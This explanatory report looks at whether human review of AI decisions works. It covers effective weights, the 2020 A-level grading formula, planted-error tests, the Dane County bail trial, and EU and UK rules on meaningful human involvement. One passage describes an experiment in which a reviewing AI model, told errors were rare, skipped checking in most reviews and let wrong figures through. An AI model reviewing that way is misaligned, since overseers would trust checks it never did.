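They suggest training AI systems to predict what people miss and designing displays that separate new information from what the person already has. For example, hiring software could show a recruiter the result of a skills test she hasn't seen, instead of a score that mixes it with the answers she has just read. If a formula combines the judgements, the company can estimate the correlation from past cases and use it to set the best weight.

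### Scores that vary more

Even independent judgements have unequal influence if one set of scores varies more than the other. A recruiter who gives everyone 70 can't affect the order of the applicants, so her effective weight is zero whatever the formula says. For two independent inputs with nominal weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ and standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, the effective weight of the first is

*w*₁²σ₁² ÷ (*w*₁²σ₁² + *w*₂²σ₂²).

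Suppose the software's scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, the recruiter's scores have a standard deviation of 5, and both sets of scores have a nominal weight of one half. The software contributes 0.25 × 400 = 100 to the variance of the final scores, and the recruiter contributes 0.25 × 25 = 6.25. The software therefore accounts for 94% of the variance (100 ÷ 106.25).

The difference can change who gets the job. In the next example, the software's average score is 50 and the recruiter's is 70.

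| Applicant | Software | Recruiter | Average of the two | Average after standardising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 80 | 60.0 | +0.75 |
| B | 60 | 65 | 62.5 | −0.25 |

The recruiter thinks applicant A is exceptional by her standards, while the software scores A only slightly below average. Applicant B still wins on the plain average, because B leads by 20 points in the software's scores and A leads by only 15 in the recruiter's. A recruiter who understood this could gain influence by giving scores of 20 and 95 where a more cautious colleague would give 60 and 75.

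To correct this, the company standardises the scores by subtracting each judge's average and dividing by that judge's standard deviation, as in the last column. Equal nominal weights then have equal effect, but unequal nominal weights still differ from the effective weights. With independent, standardised inputs, a nominal weight of 0.8 gives an effective weight of 0.64 ÷ 0.68 = 94%, so the recruiter whose nominal weight fell from a half to a fifth accounts for only 6% of the differences in combined scores.

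Standardising scores also has risks. Equal influence isn't a goal in itself, and if a recruiter's scores vary little because she learns little from interviews, stretching them magnifies noise. Comparing each recruiter's scores with her own average is also unfair unless the recruiters see similar applicants, because an applicant in a strong group would lose marks for being in it.

### Reviewing only one outcome

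Many organisations check one kind of decision much more carefully than the other, as the manager in the opening example did. This can greatly change the results, even if the reviewer is unbiased.

In the first section's example, 400 of the 1,000 applicants would do well. The software invited 300 and rejected 700. Suppose a reviewer corrects half the errors she sees and overturns a tenth of the correct decisions.

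| Decisions reviewed | People invited | Unsuitable people invited | Suitable people rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | 100 | 200 |
| Invitations only | 230 | 50 | 220 |
| Rejections only | 450 | 150 | 100 |
| Both | 380 | 100 | 120 |

The same reviewer can leave the company with either 230 or 450 people to interview. Reviewing only the invitations will also look more successful than it is, because the company sees the number of unsuitable interviewees fall by half but never finds out that it turned away 20 more people who would have done well.

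Letting reviewers override in only one direction has a similar effect. Suppose a teacher and a computer grade an essay independently, and each is always off by one grade, equally often too high and too low. If the teacher can raise the computer's grade but not lower it, the student gets the higher of the two. That grade is too high three times out of four, and half a grade too high on average, even though neither grader is biased.

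Organisations can correct this by reviewing both outcomes and letting reviewers change the result either way. Those that can't review both in full can check a random sample of the outcome they usually ignore. An organisation may have good reason to guard more carefully against one error, as when a clinic worries most about missed cancers. The clinic can do this openly by moving the threshold, and then measure how many more false alarms result.

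### Different weights for different groups

If people's judgements are more generous than the AI's on average, a group benefits when human input counts for more. The advantage of one group over another is roughly

difference in weight on human judgement × (average human score − average AI score).

Suppose recruiters score applicants 10 points higher than the software does. A company gives its recruiters full weight in small branches, which have too few past employees to train the software, and a weight of 0.3 in large ones. Applicants to small branches then score 7 points higher than equally good applicants to large ones. If small branches are mostly in wealthy areas, the rule favours people who live there, even though it isn't based on who the applicants are.

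Something similar happened to hundreds of thousands of students in England in 2020.

### The English A-level grades of 2020

Students in England usually take exams called A-levels at 18, and universities use the results to select applicants. In March 2020 the government cancelled that summer's exams because of the pandemic. Ofqual, the exams regulator, had advised holding them with social distancing. The education secretary instead told Ofqual to standardise grades from teachers and to avoid excessive grade inflation.

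Schools gave each student a grade in each subject and ranked the students within each grade. Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) reports that the teachers' grades would have raised the share of A grades or better from 25.2% in 2019 to 37.7%. Almost all the teachers Ofqual interviewed said they had generally predicted how students would do on a good day. Some schools were also likely to have been more generous than others, which would have been unfair to students with stricter teachers.

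#### The calculation in large classes

For each subject at each school, a statistical model predicted how many students should get each grade. It started from the school's recent results and adjusted them if the new students had done better or worse in earlier exams than their predecessors.

In Ofqual's worked example, 42.7% of a school's recent students had achieved a B or better. The new class of 35 had a stronger record, so the predicted share rose to 47.5%. The top 17 students in the teachers' ranking therefore got a provisional grade of B or better, and the 18th got a C, even if the teachers had awarded that student a B. A final national adjustment could still change the grades of students near a boundary.

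Shortly before results day, Cuthbert (2020) complained in *A-Levels 2020* that teachers' grades were largely irrelevant and only their ranking of students counted. This was correct for large classes, where teachers almost entirely determined which students got each grade but had no say in how many did.

#### The formula for small classes

A school with three music students can't sensibly base their grades on the handful who took music before them. Ofqual therefore gave teachers' grades more weight in small classes, using the formula

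share of students at a grade or better = *w* × teachers' share + (1 − *w*) × model's share.

The weight *w* depended on a measure of class size, *n*:

- *w* = 1 if *n* was below 5
- *w* = (15 − *n*) ÷ 10 if *n* was from 5 to 15
- *w* = 0 if *n* was above 15.

The measure combined the current class with the students in the historical data:

*n* = 1 ÷ (0.5 ÷ current students + 0.5 ÷ past students).

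This is a harmonic mean, which stays low if either number is low. Schools with no past students in a subject kept their teachers' grades. In the invented examples below, teachers gave 60% of the class an A or better, and the model predicted that 30% would get those grades.

| Current students | Past students | *n* | Weight on teachers' grades | Share awarded A or better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 4.5 | 1 | 60% |
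| 8 | 24 | 12 | 0.3 | 39% |
| 10 | 30 | 15 | 0 | 30% |
| 30 | 90 | 45 | 0 | 30% |

The rule depended on more than the current class, though many accounts describe it otherwise. Teachers of a class of 10 could also have no influence on the grade totals, as the third row shows.

Ofqual considered a smoother formula that would have given teachers' grades a weight of 6 ÷ (*n* + 6), or a third at *n* = 12 and a sixth at *n* = 30. It rejected this formula because it wanted the model alone to determine the totals in larger classes.

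Ofqual also expected the chosen rule to raise grades in small classes, because research had long shown that teachers tend to be optimistic. In a simulation with 2019 data, the rule raised the share of A grades or better by 0.9 percentage points overall, but by 5 points or more in some small subjects. Ofqual could have kept the national total steady by lowering grades in large classes, but students there would then have received lower grades because other teachers were generous. It let the total rise instead. Students in large classes kept their grades, but they were competing for university places with students whose grades had been raised.

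#### Who gained

About a fifth of A-level entries in 2019 came from classes small enough for teachers' grades to count under this rule. The share varied greatly by subject, and the 2020 results followed it closely.

| Subject | Schools where only teachers' grades counted | Schools where only the model counted | A grades or better, compared with the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latin | 72% | 3% | +19.7 points |
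| German | 70% | 2% | +15.8 points |
| Further mathematics | 38% | 18% | +6.3 points |
| Biology | 8% | 66% | +0.6 points |
| Mathematics | 9% | 71% | +0.4 points |

Students who took both mathematics and further mathematics provide a useful check, because they were the same people in classes of different sizes. In 2019, 73% of them did better in mathematics than in further mathematics. In 2020 only 57% did, and the share who did better in further mathematics rose from 0.2% to 3.1%. This is hard to explain except by the weight given to teachers' grades.

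The effect on private schools is less certain. Their share of A grades or better rose by 4.7 points, compared with 2.0 at comprehensives and 0.3 at sixth-form and further education colleges. Channel 4 FactCheck (2020) reported estimates that private schools entered an average of 9.4 students per A-level subject, compared with 11 at schools run by local authorities and 33 at colleges. The large number of students per subject at colleges fits their tiny rise very well. The difference between 9.4 and 11 seems too small to explain why private schools gained more than comprehensives, although private schools could have had more very small classes despite the similar averages. Private schools also started from 43.9%, compared with 19.8% at comprehensives, so the proportional increase was about a tenth at both. FactCheck concluded that small classes might explain all or part of the private schools'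 gain, but that the published data weren't enough to tell.

#### The withdrawal

Students received their grades on Thursday 13 August. About 39% of entries got a lower grade than teachers had given, and protests began immediately. Scotland had already abandoned a similar system that week.

The Education Committee's *The Impact of Covid-19 on education and children's services* (2020) includes Ofqual chair Roger Taylor's account of the following weekend. On Saturday afternoon, Ofqual published rules for appeals based on mock exams. The education secretary objected by telephone that evening, and Ofqual took the rules down. By Sunday evening, its board saw using the teachers' grades as the only orderly way forward. On Monday 17 August, Ofqual announced that every student would get the higher of the teacher's grade and the calculated one.

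Noden, Rutherford and colleagues (2021) found in *Grading gaps in summer 2020* that 68% of candidates had at least one grade raised as a result. The new rule almost completely removed the different treatment of large and small classes, but it also meant that the calculated grade could raise a teacher's grade, as it did for about 2% of entries, but never lower it.

#### The regulator's defence

A rule that depends on class size treats school types differently if their classes differ in size, even if the rule doesn't refer to school type. Ofqual told FactCheck that its model did not distinguish between types of school and "therefore contains no bias" for or against any of them, but the second claim doesn't follow from the first.

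In *Written statement from Chair of Ofqual to the Education Select Committee*, Taylor apologised for the distress and accepted that the rule had benefited smaller schools, and private schools in particular. Ofqual had known about the problem but could not solve it. Taylor maintained that standardisation still reduced private schools' relative advantage, compared with using teachers' grades for everyone. The calculated grades could be fairer than teachers' grades overall and still favour students in small classes.

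Taylor also doubted that a better algorithm would have saved the policy. He asked MPs to imagine 1,000 students who each have an 80% chance of an A. In a normal year, about 200 of them would miss the A on exam day. In 2020 the calculation had to select the 200, and none of them had sat an exam. Students could reasonably object to that even if the totals were right.

Human review came too late to help. Ofqual had estimated that about 0.2% of the model's grades would be anomalous, mainly those of very able students at schools with poor past results, and it left these to appeals. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence* (2021) criticised the limited human review of individual results before release and noted that regulators had not published their full methods in advance. According to Cuthbert, Ofqual published its class-size limits only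 on 7 August, six days before the results.

#### What later studies found

Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020) reports no evidence that the calculated or final grades were systematically biased against disadvantaged students. Noden and colleagues also found no link between students' social background and whether their teachers' grades and calculated grades differed by a total of three or more grades.

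These findings are reassuring about individual students, but they don't rule out the possibility that the class-size rule distorted results. Noden and colleagues compared students after taking account of their schools and subjects, which removes most of the difference between a small private school and a large college. They also lacked background information for more than 40% of candidates at private schools and at sixth-form colleges. Their figures by subject do fit the rule. Teachers' grades were higher than the calculated ones for 51% of entries in biology, where most schools had large classes, but only 23% in product design, where most had small ones.

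Stratton, Zanin and Noden (2021), in *An evaluation of centre assessment grades from summer 2020*, found that teachers' grades were about half a grade higher than exam results in previous years, and slightly more generous in small classes and at private schools. The rule therefore gave teachers the most influence where they were a little more generous than usual, although these differences explained very little of the variation in grades.

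Stratton and colleagues also mention that schools had guidance on checking their grades against past results. The model used past results too, so in classes where Ofqual combined the school's grades with the model's, the school's past results could count twice.

#### Publishing the effective weights

An organisation can remedy unequal weights by calculating the effective weight of human input for each group and publishing it before anyone receives a result. Ofqual could have shown how much teachers' grades would count, on average, at each type of school, so that people could debate the rule before it affected anyone's university place. Ofqual had reasons to keep the full model secret, since schools could have used it to calculate their students' grades in advance, but it could have released the averages alone.

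Published weights can still be unfair. Ofqual could also have lowered teachers' grades in small classes by the average amount that teachers over-graded nationally. This would have narrowed the advantage of small classes, but it would have penalised teachers who had graded accurately, whom Ofqual had no reliable way to identify. In a class of three, lowering even one grade is a large correction.

### Overrides as training data

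Reviewers' mistakes can also affect later decisions. Companies may train the next version of an AI on final decisions, assuming that a person has corrected them. The AI then learns the reviewers' errors along with their corrections.

In an earlier example, a reviewer changed 150 of an AI's 1,000 decisions and raised the number of errors from 100 to 130. A new version of the AI that perfectly copied the reviewed decisions would be 87% accurate, while the old one was 90% accurate. If the company tested both versions against the reviewed decisions, the old one would appear to score 85% and the new one 100%, so the company would mistake a decline in accuracy for a large improvement.

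The damage can build up each time software is retrained on human decisions. Suppose software correctly recommends 100 applicants who have had career breaks, and recruiters wrongly reject a fifth of them. A new version trained to match those decisions recommends 80 of the next 100 such applicants. If recruiters again reject a fifth, 64 remain, and after a third round only 51. By then the software rejects many of these applicants before a recruiter sees them, so the recruiters' bias appears to come from the software.

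This example is a worst case. Random mistakes partly cancel out over thousands of cases, but consistent ones don't. Kentucky's judges overrode the algorithm more often for Black defendants, and a tool trained on their decisions could have learned to treat those defendants differently. One-sided review adds to the problem. If reviewers can only overturn rejections, every correction makes the next version more lenient.

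Where possible, the company should train its AI on what actually happened, such as how well the people it hired performed. For cases without a known outcome, it can use judgements that reviewers made before seeing the AI's output, and have a second person check a sample. It should label overrides as opinions and keep them separate from verified corrections. It also needs test cases whose answers don't come from the reviewers, because otherwise it only measures how well the new version imitates them.

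## How can an organisation test whether human review works?

An organisation can test human review by counting the errors that reviewers correct and the errors they introduce. The override rate, the share of AI outputs that reviewers change, is easier to measure but hard to interpret by itself. A rate of 2% may mean that the AI is nearly always right or that reviewers are barely checking its outputs.

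### What the override rate leaves out

Each of the three invented services below handles 1,000 yes-or-no cases, and reviewers override the AI 20 times in each.

| | Good AI, careful reviewers | Weak AI, inattentive reviewers | Good AI, poor overrides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| AI errors | 20 | 150 | 20 |
| Errors that reviewers caught | 18 | 18 | 4 |
| Correct outputs that reviewers spoiled | 2 | 2 | 16 |
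| Catch rate | 90% | 12% | 20% |
| Spoil rate | 0.2% | 0.2% | 1.6% |
| Net effect | +16 | +16 | −12 |
| Errors left | 4 | 134 | 32 |

The catch rate is the share of the AI's errors that reviewers correct, and the spoil rate is the share of its correct outputs that they wrongly change. The net effect is

errors removed − errors added = catch rate × AI errors − spoil rate × correct AI outputs.

In the first two services, reviewers are right in 90% of their overrides and remove the same number of errors, but the second service still makes 134 mistakes. The Northwell radiologists had a 2% override rate, and 89% of their overrides were correct. Either kind of service could produce those results, because specialists checked only the disagreements. An organisation that publishes its override rate should therefore publish the other figures with it.

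An organisation can also use the net effect to work out how much review time it spends per error removed. If each review in the first service takes five minutes, reviewers spend 5,000 minutes to remove 16 errors, or about 310 minutes per error. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) proposes a break-even rule for AI tools, under which this review is worthwhile only if an error would take more time than that to put right.

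Ordinary records can hide a low catch rate because they contain only the errors someone noticed. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) calculates that an organisation sees *Vpd* errors and misses *Vp*(1 − *d*), where *V* is the number of outputs, *p* is the AI's error rate and *d* is the catch rate. With an error rate of 5% and a catch rate of 30%, 1,000 cases produce 15 visible errors and 35 hidden ones. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) suggests that AI companies should log whether someone found each defect during review, after review or once the output was in use. The number found after review or in use is the minimum number that reviewers missed.

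Before running any test, an organisation can check whether its reviewers have enough time. If a proper review takes six minutes per case, 600 cases a week take 60 hours, which is too much for one full-time reviewer.

Records of what reviewers looked at can also help to explain a low override rate. Lijo had one AI model check business briefs drafted by another, and logged every figure the reviewing model looked up. In one test, the reviewing model checked every line of 20 drafts and corrected nothing, because the drafts contained no errors. In another, Lijo told it that 3% of drafts contained an error when 30% actually did. It looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and a wrong figure got through in 22.5% of the briefs. Human reviewers may behave differently, but an employer could record whether a recruiter opened an applicant's answers before agreeing with the score.

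### Planted errors

An organisation can measure the share of errors reviewers catch by slipping cases with known errors into their work and withdrawing those cases before they take effect. The PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises a simulation of this by Biro and colleagues, in which twenty primary care doctors each edited 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained errors. On average, the doctors missed two thirds of the faulty drafts, and only one corrected all four. Yet 90% of them agreed that the drafts were trustworthy, so asking reviewers for their opinion of a system is no substitute for testing whether they catch its errors.

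The result of a test depends on which errors the testers plant. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), AI reviewers' detection mostly rose as the errors became more blatant. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), Litvak planted 100 errors in 10 psychology papers. The AI systems together caught 93, and the seven they all missed were omissions, made by deleting information. Biro's doctors caught only about a quarter to a third of both omissions and factual errors, according to *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026). A good test should include both types of error.

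The test should also include plenty of correct outputs. Litvak did not measure false alarms, so a system that objected to everything could have scored very well. Correct outputs let the organisation measure the spoil rate and keep planted errors from becoming too common. In Biro's test, 22% of the drafts were faulty, which may have kept the doctors more alert than a 1% error rate would have.

Small tests are imprecise. If reviewers catch 14 of 20 planted errors, the true catch rate could easily be anywhere from 46% to 88%. If they catch 140 of 200, the range narrows to 63–76%. Even a large test can't show how often the AI makes errors in real cases, which the organisation needs to know to calculate the net effect.

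### Recording judgements before the AI's output

An organisation can use real cases to measure the missing error rate if it later learns the correct answers. If reviewers also record their judgement before they see the AI's output, the organisation can compare that judgement, the AI's output and the final decision on the same cases. The figures below are invented.

| First answers | Cases | Final decision right |
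|---|---|---|
| Both right | 700 | 700 |
| Only the person right | 80 | 55 |
| Only the AI right | 150 | 120 |
| Both wrong | 70 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 875 |

Across 1,000 cases, reviewers alone were right in 78%, the AI alone in 85% and the two together in 87.5%. Reviewers corrected 55 of the AI's 150 errors but changed 30 of its 850 correct outputs to wrong ones, a net gain of 25 correct decisions. They also abandoned 25 of their own correct answers after seeing the AI's, which an override rate would not measure.

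This test changes the process it measures, because people who have already given an answer may stick to it, as the veterinary radiologists did. Its results apply best to an organisation that keeps asking for a first judgement after the test.

### A second, blind reviewer

An organisation can have a second reviewer check a random sample of finished cases without seeing the AI's output or the first reviewer's decision. This leaves the first reviewer's work unchanged and can reveal errors that the AI and the first reviewer both made. Lijo recommends a similar blind audit of work done with and without AI.

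The second reviewer will also miss some errors. Suppose human review reduces the error rate from 10% to 6%, but the second reviewer finds only half of the errors. The audit would show a fall from 5% to 3%, so review would seem to prevent only half as many errors as it does. Lijo points out that missing the same share of errors in both groups can shrink a difference between them but can't create one. A second reviewer who is better at spotting one kind of error could create a difference if that kind is more common in one group.

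### Random assignment

The strongest test is for the organisation to assign cases at random to the AI alone, a person alone or both. Random assignment makes the three groups of cases similar, so comparing the results of "both" with those of "AI alone" shows what the reviewers add, and comparing them with those of "person alone" shows what the AI adds.

Such a trial needs about 3,200 cases in each group, or nearly 10,000 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in errors from 10% to 8%. The organisation may also be unable to let the AI decide alone, for legal or ethical reasons.

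### The Dane County bail trial

Dane County, Wisconsin, avoided that last problem by randomising only whether a judge saw a risk score. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, the Public Safety Assessment used defendants' age, criminal history and current charge to rate their risk of missing court or committing a new crime. A formula turned the ratings into a recommendation for either cash bail or a signature bond, which requires no deposit. The judge saw the recommendation only in even-numbered cases, as Raji and Liu (2025) explain in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*.

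In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) analysed 1,891 first arrests from the trial. They treated two kinds of decision as errors, giving a signature bond to someone who went on to commit a new crime and imposing cash bail on someone who would not have committed one. They couldn't observe the second kind directly, because nobody knows how people who received cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond.

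Randomisation still made it possible to measure the score's effect on unnecessary bail. Suppose that 75 of every 100 defendants would commit no new crime on a signature bond. This number should be about the same with and without the score. If the judge gives signature bonds to 60 of these 75 people without the score and to 58 with it, unnecessary bail rises from 15 people to 17. The true number is unknown, but if it were 80 instead of 75, the rise would still be two.

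#### Assessing the AI alone

The score never decided a defendant's case alone, but the researchers knew what it would have recommended in every case, so they could work out the best and worst results it could have had on its own. This simplified example uses 100 invented cases and counts both kinds of error equally.

| Score recommends | Judge chose | Cases | Known outcomes | Extra errors if the score had decided |
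|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the judge | Either | 72 | Not needed | 0 |
| Cash bail | Signature bond | 20 | 15 committed no new crime, 5 did | +10 |
| Signature bond | Cash bail | 8 | None | −8 to +8 |
| Total | | 100 | | +2 to +18 |

In the second row, the score would have been wrong about 15 people and the judge was wrong about five. The third row has eight unknown cases. Even if the score had been right about all eight, it would have made more errors overall than the judge. With 12 unknown cases instead of eight, the comparison would have been inconclusive.

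#### What the trial found

The judge departed from the recommendation in just over 30% of cases. Seeing the recommendation raised the judge's agreement with it by 5.6 percentage points but did not significantly change the judge's accuracy. Relying on the score alone, or on Llama 3, an older language model that the researchers gave the same information, would have led to more unnecessary cash bail than the judge's decisions did.

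However, across all defendants, the judge was clearly better only if unnecessary cash bail counted at least 1.78 times as much as a missed crime, and the result was inconclusive with equal weights. The score also recommended cash bail more often than the judge imposed it, so a different threshold might have removed some of its disadvantage. Angelova and colleagues avoided this problem in their bail study by comparing judges with an algorithm at the same release rate, and found that most judges did worse than the algorithm.

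Ben-Michael and colleagues used interim data from about 40% of the trial's cases. The final report, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024), also found no benefit. New criminal activity occurred in 28% of cases with the score and 27% without it, and missed court dates, days in jail and racial fairness did not differ significantly. The researchers' best guess is that the score predicted risk poorly and that bail changed the behaviour of only about 5% of defendants. If so, even much better bail decisions would have done little to reduce crime. A trial should therefore measure the quality of decisions as well as their outcomes.

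### Why one short trial can mislead

The Dane County judge saw the score in only half of the cases, and might have used it differently if it had always been there. Someone who wants to treat all defendants consistently might ignore a score that is often missing. Raji and Liu model this as

chance of following the score = *b* + *a* × share of earlier cases with a score,

where *b* is the chance without earlier exposure and *a* is the effect of exposure. Suppose *b* is 0.2 and *a* is 0.4. A judge who sees the score half the time follows it in 40% of the cases where they would otherwise disagree, while one who always sees it follows it in 60%. If the score recommends bail 30 percentage points more often than the judge would, the trial measures a 12-point increase in bail (0.4 × 30), but full use of the score would produce an 18-point increase.

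Other reactions could bias the result differently. Judges who have seen many high-risk scores may stop responding to them, and full use of the scores would then have less effect than the trial suggests. Judges may also trust the score less after noticing mistakes.

Imai's team tested whether one case affected the next and found no evidence that it did. Raji and Liu reply that the test couldn't detect this kind of influence, because it compared different orders of cases and the judge saw the score half the time in each order. They suggest randomising judges as well, so that some see the score in every case and others never do. Their evidence comes from simulations with assumed behaviour, so it shows how a trial could mislead but not whether this one did.

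#### Changes over months

Reviewers can also change as they get used to a system. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials and found that only 51 dealt with such changes. They distinguish several effects. These invented results from the sixth month of a trial illustrate them.

| Reviewers' access to the AI | Accuracy |
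|---|---|
| Never had it | 80% |
| Got it today for the first time | 86% |
| Have had it throughout | 83% |
| Had it until yesterday | 76% |

The immediate effect, the only one a one-day trial would have shown, is a gain of six points (86 − 80). Habituation, the effect of getting used to the AI, is a loss of three (83 − 86), which leaves an overall gain of three. The skilling effect, the difference between reviewers who have just lost the AI and those who never had it, is a loss of four (76 − 80), which suggests that the first group has lost skill.

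Wang and Baiocchi propose measuring all of these effects by randomly assigning reviewers to have the AI throughout, not at all, only from a certain date or only until a certain date, with the dates varying between reviewers. Randomising case by case can't separate the effects, because every reviewer soon has experience both with and without the AI.

However, the new design needs many reviewers. In simulations where people increasingly followed the AI, it estimated the overall effect better than randomising individual cases only when the number of reviewers exceeded a threshold, which ranged from about 175 to 3,700 depending on how strongly past exposure influenced them. In smaller trials, randomising individual cases gave a better estimate despite its bias. A smaller organisation could give some reviewers the AI throughout and others no AI, and repeat its planted-error tests every few months.

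### Testing decisions that have no correct answer

When a decision has no correct answer to measure against, an organisation can still test whether reviewers are consistent. It can give several reviewers the same case, or give one reviewer the same case twice, some weeks apart.

Agreement between reviewers may be poor. In *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026), 10 annotators rated the same 50 suspected errors by a clinical AI. The study measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.28 for whether there was an error, 0.16 for the risk of moderate or severe harm, and 0.04 for whether the AI's decision was unacceptable. These annotators did not share a standard for what was acceptable, although kappa can also be low when most cases belong to the same category, as suspected errors might.

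Agreement between reviewers doesn't by itself show that review works, because reviewers who approve everything also agree perfectly. The organisation should therefore compare the judgements reviewers make before they see the AI's output. It can also change an irrelevant detail in a case, such as an applicant's name, and check whether the decision changes.

An organisation can also test the reasons reviewers give. A colleague can check whether each reason is true of the case and relevant under the organisation's rules. The colleague can also read the reasons without seeing the decision and try to guess it. A reason such as "overall impression" doesn't explain a decision if reviewers give it as often for rejections as for invitations. Reasons that pass these checks may still not be the real ones, because a reviewer can make up a good reason after deciding.

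The success rate of appeals is useful but easy to misread. If 20 of 1,000 rejected applicants appeal and 10 succeed, the success rate is 50%, but the other 980 decisions could be much better or just as bad. The organisation can find out more by mixing a random sample of those decisions into the appeal panel's work, without telling the panel which applicants appealed or what the AI recommended.

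## When does human review count in law?

Human review generally counts in law when a qualified person weighs the case while they can still change the result. The legal test is called meaningful human involvement. In the European Union, the UK and California, a decision that passes it falls outside the special rules on automated decisions. An employer then doesn't have to offer the protections in those rules, such as a right to contest the result, but discrimination law and the rest of data protection law still apply.

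Companies therefore have a reason to involve a person in the decision, and if the test is weak, they can meet it with little effort. How regulators and courts interpret a few words determines whether the manager's clicks on the red applications in the opening example count as human review.

### Article 22 of the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main data protection law. Its Article 22 restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, as when software refuses a loan or rejects a job applicant. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) lists three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has given explicit consent. Whoever relies on the contract or consent exception must let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of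 view and contest the decision.

Guidelines issued by European regulators in 2017 require more than a token human review to take a decision outside Article 22. They reject a literal reading of "solely", under which any human act would be enough. According to the ICO's 2019 summary of the European position, written when the UK still applied the same rule, reviewers must have the authority and competence to go against a recommendation, and they must weigh it up using all the available data and any additional factors.

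The regulator also warned that decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with an AI and can't show that they have genuinely assessed its outputs, according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019). Both conditions are necessary, because a careful reviewer of a very accurate AI will also agree with it nearly every time.

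In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000, partly for breaking this rule. Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software deactivated drivers' accounts when it flagged possible fraud or when customer ratings were too low, and the drivers lost their income from Uber while their accounts were closed. Uber has appealed, according to *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, a notice from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators.

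The Uber case was easy on the question of human review because nobody assessed the drivers' cases before the software acted. The Dutch authority's deputy chair said that a human being should have "looked at" the decisions first (Rijo, 2026, *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*). Just looking at them would not have been enough under the 2017 guidelines. Harder cases may follow, since the EDPB has chosen automated recruitment for its members' joint enforcement action in 2027.

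### When the score is the decision

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. After a lender refused someone a loan because of a poor score, the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had reached that score. SCHUFA gave only general information and argued that the lender, not SCHUFA, had made the decision.

The Court of Justice of the European Union disagreed in December 2023, holding that producing a score is itself an automated decision when another company "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. Otherwise, applicants could be left without an explanation, because the lender had never seen the calculation and the agency that could explain it would have no duty to do so under the rules on automated decisions.

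The same reasoning could apply to a company that makes hiring software, if employers reject nearly everyone the software gives a low score. This is an inference, because the court was ruling on credit. But the judgment makes it risky for a software maker to assume that its scores fall outside Article 22 because its customers' hiring managers are involved in the decision.

The court gave no figure for "strongly". The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to a refusal in almost every case. This suggests that the score drove the refusals, but a lender might refuse the same people after studying their income and debts. A better check would compare applicants just above and just below the lender's cutoff. If the lender refused 20% of applicants one point above it and 90% of those one point below, most of the 70-percentage-point jump would have to come from the score,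 because the two groups' finances are almost the same. The red triangle on the veterinary X-rays showed the AI's influence in the same way.

### The UK rules since February 2026

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since rewritten the rules on automated decisions. Articles 22A to 22D replaced Article 22 on 5 February 2026, under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The regulator describes the new approach as "a right of challenge with safeguards" in place of a prohibition with exceptions, according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance*.

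UK organisations may now let software make significant decisions by itself if they provide four safeguards. They must give people information about the decision, let them respond to it, offer human intervention and let them contest the result. Stricter conditions apply if the decision uses sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity.

Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying this test must also consider how far the decision relies on profiling, the use of personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone. Article 22D lets ministers specify by regulation what does or doesn't count as meaningful involvement.

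The fullest interpretation so far is the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a chapter of draft guidance published on 31 March. ADM stands for automated decision-making. According to the draft, a reviewer should:

- assess the decision at a point where this can affect the outcome
- be able to influence the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to change the decision
- have the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks
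- take into account the data and other factors behind the decision.

The reviewer should meet these criteria for each decision about a person. Spot checks aren't enough, because if an employer reviews only a random sample of automatic rejections, the rest are still solely automated.

The review must also come before the organisation applies the decision. In the hiring example, designing the software comes too early to count. The recruiter who reread the answers after the rejection letter went out was too late to change the status of the original rejection, though her review could serve as the human intervention that the safeguards require. A manager who could stop the evening's emails but didn't open the files would be on the loop, and would fail the test because nobody had assessed the individual applicants.

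#### Is the guidance final?

The guidance was still a draft according to the latest public information. The ICO (2026) closed its consultation on 29 May. A new body, the Information Commission, took over the ICO's functions on 30 September, as the government announced in *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026). *AdTech 3.0* (2026), the Commission's report of 13 November, still describes the Commission's guidance on AI and automated decisions as "forthcoming".

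The regulator will also use the guidance to develop a statutory code of practice, which it must take into account when it enforces the law. Rijo (2026), in *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*, reports that the regulator was still gathering evidence for the code in the autumn. Articles 22A to 22D already bind organisations, so employers can't wait for the final text. The March draft is the best available indication of how the regulator will interpret these articles, but its details could change.

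### What the regulator found among employers

The ICO spoke to about 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 about their use of automated recruitment tools. Its main finding, quoted in Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*, was that many employers who automate recruitment are "likely relying on solely automated decisions" for part of the process.

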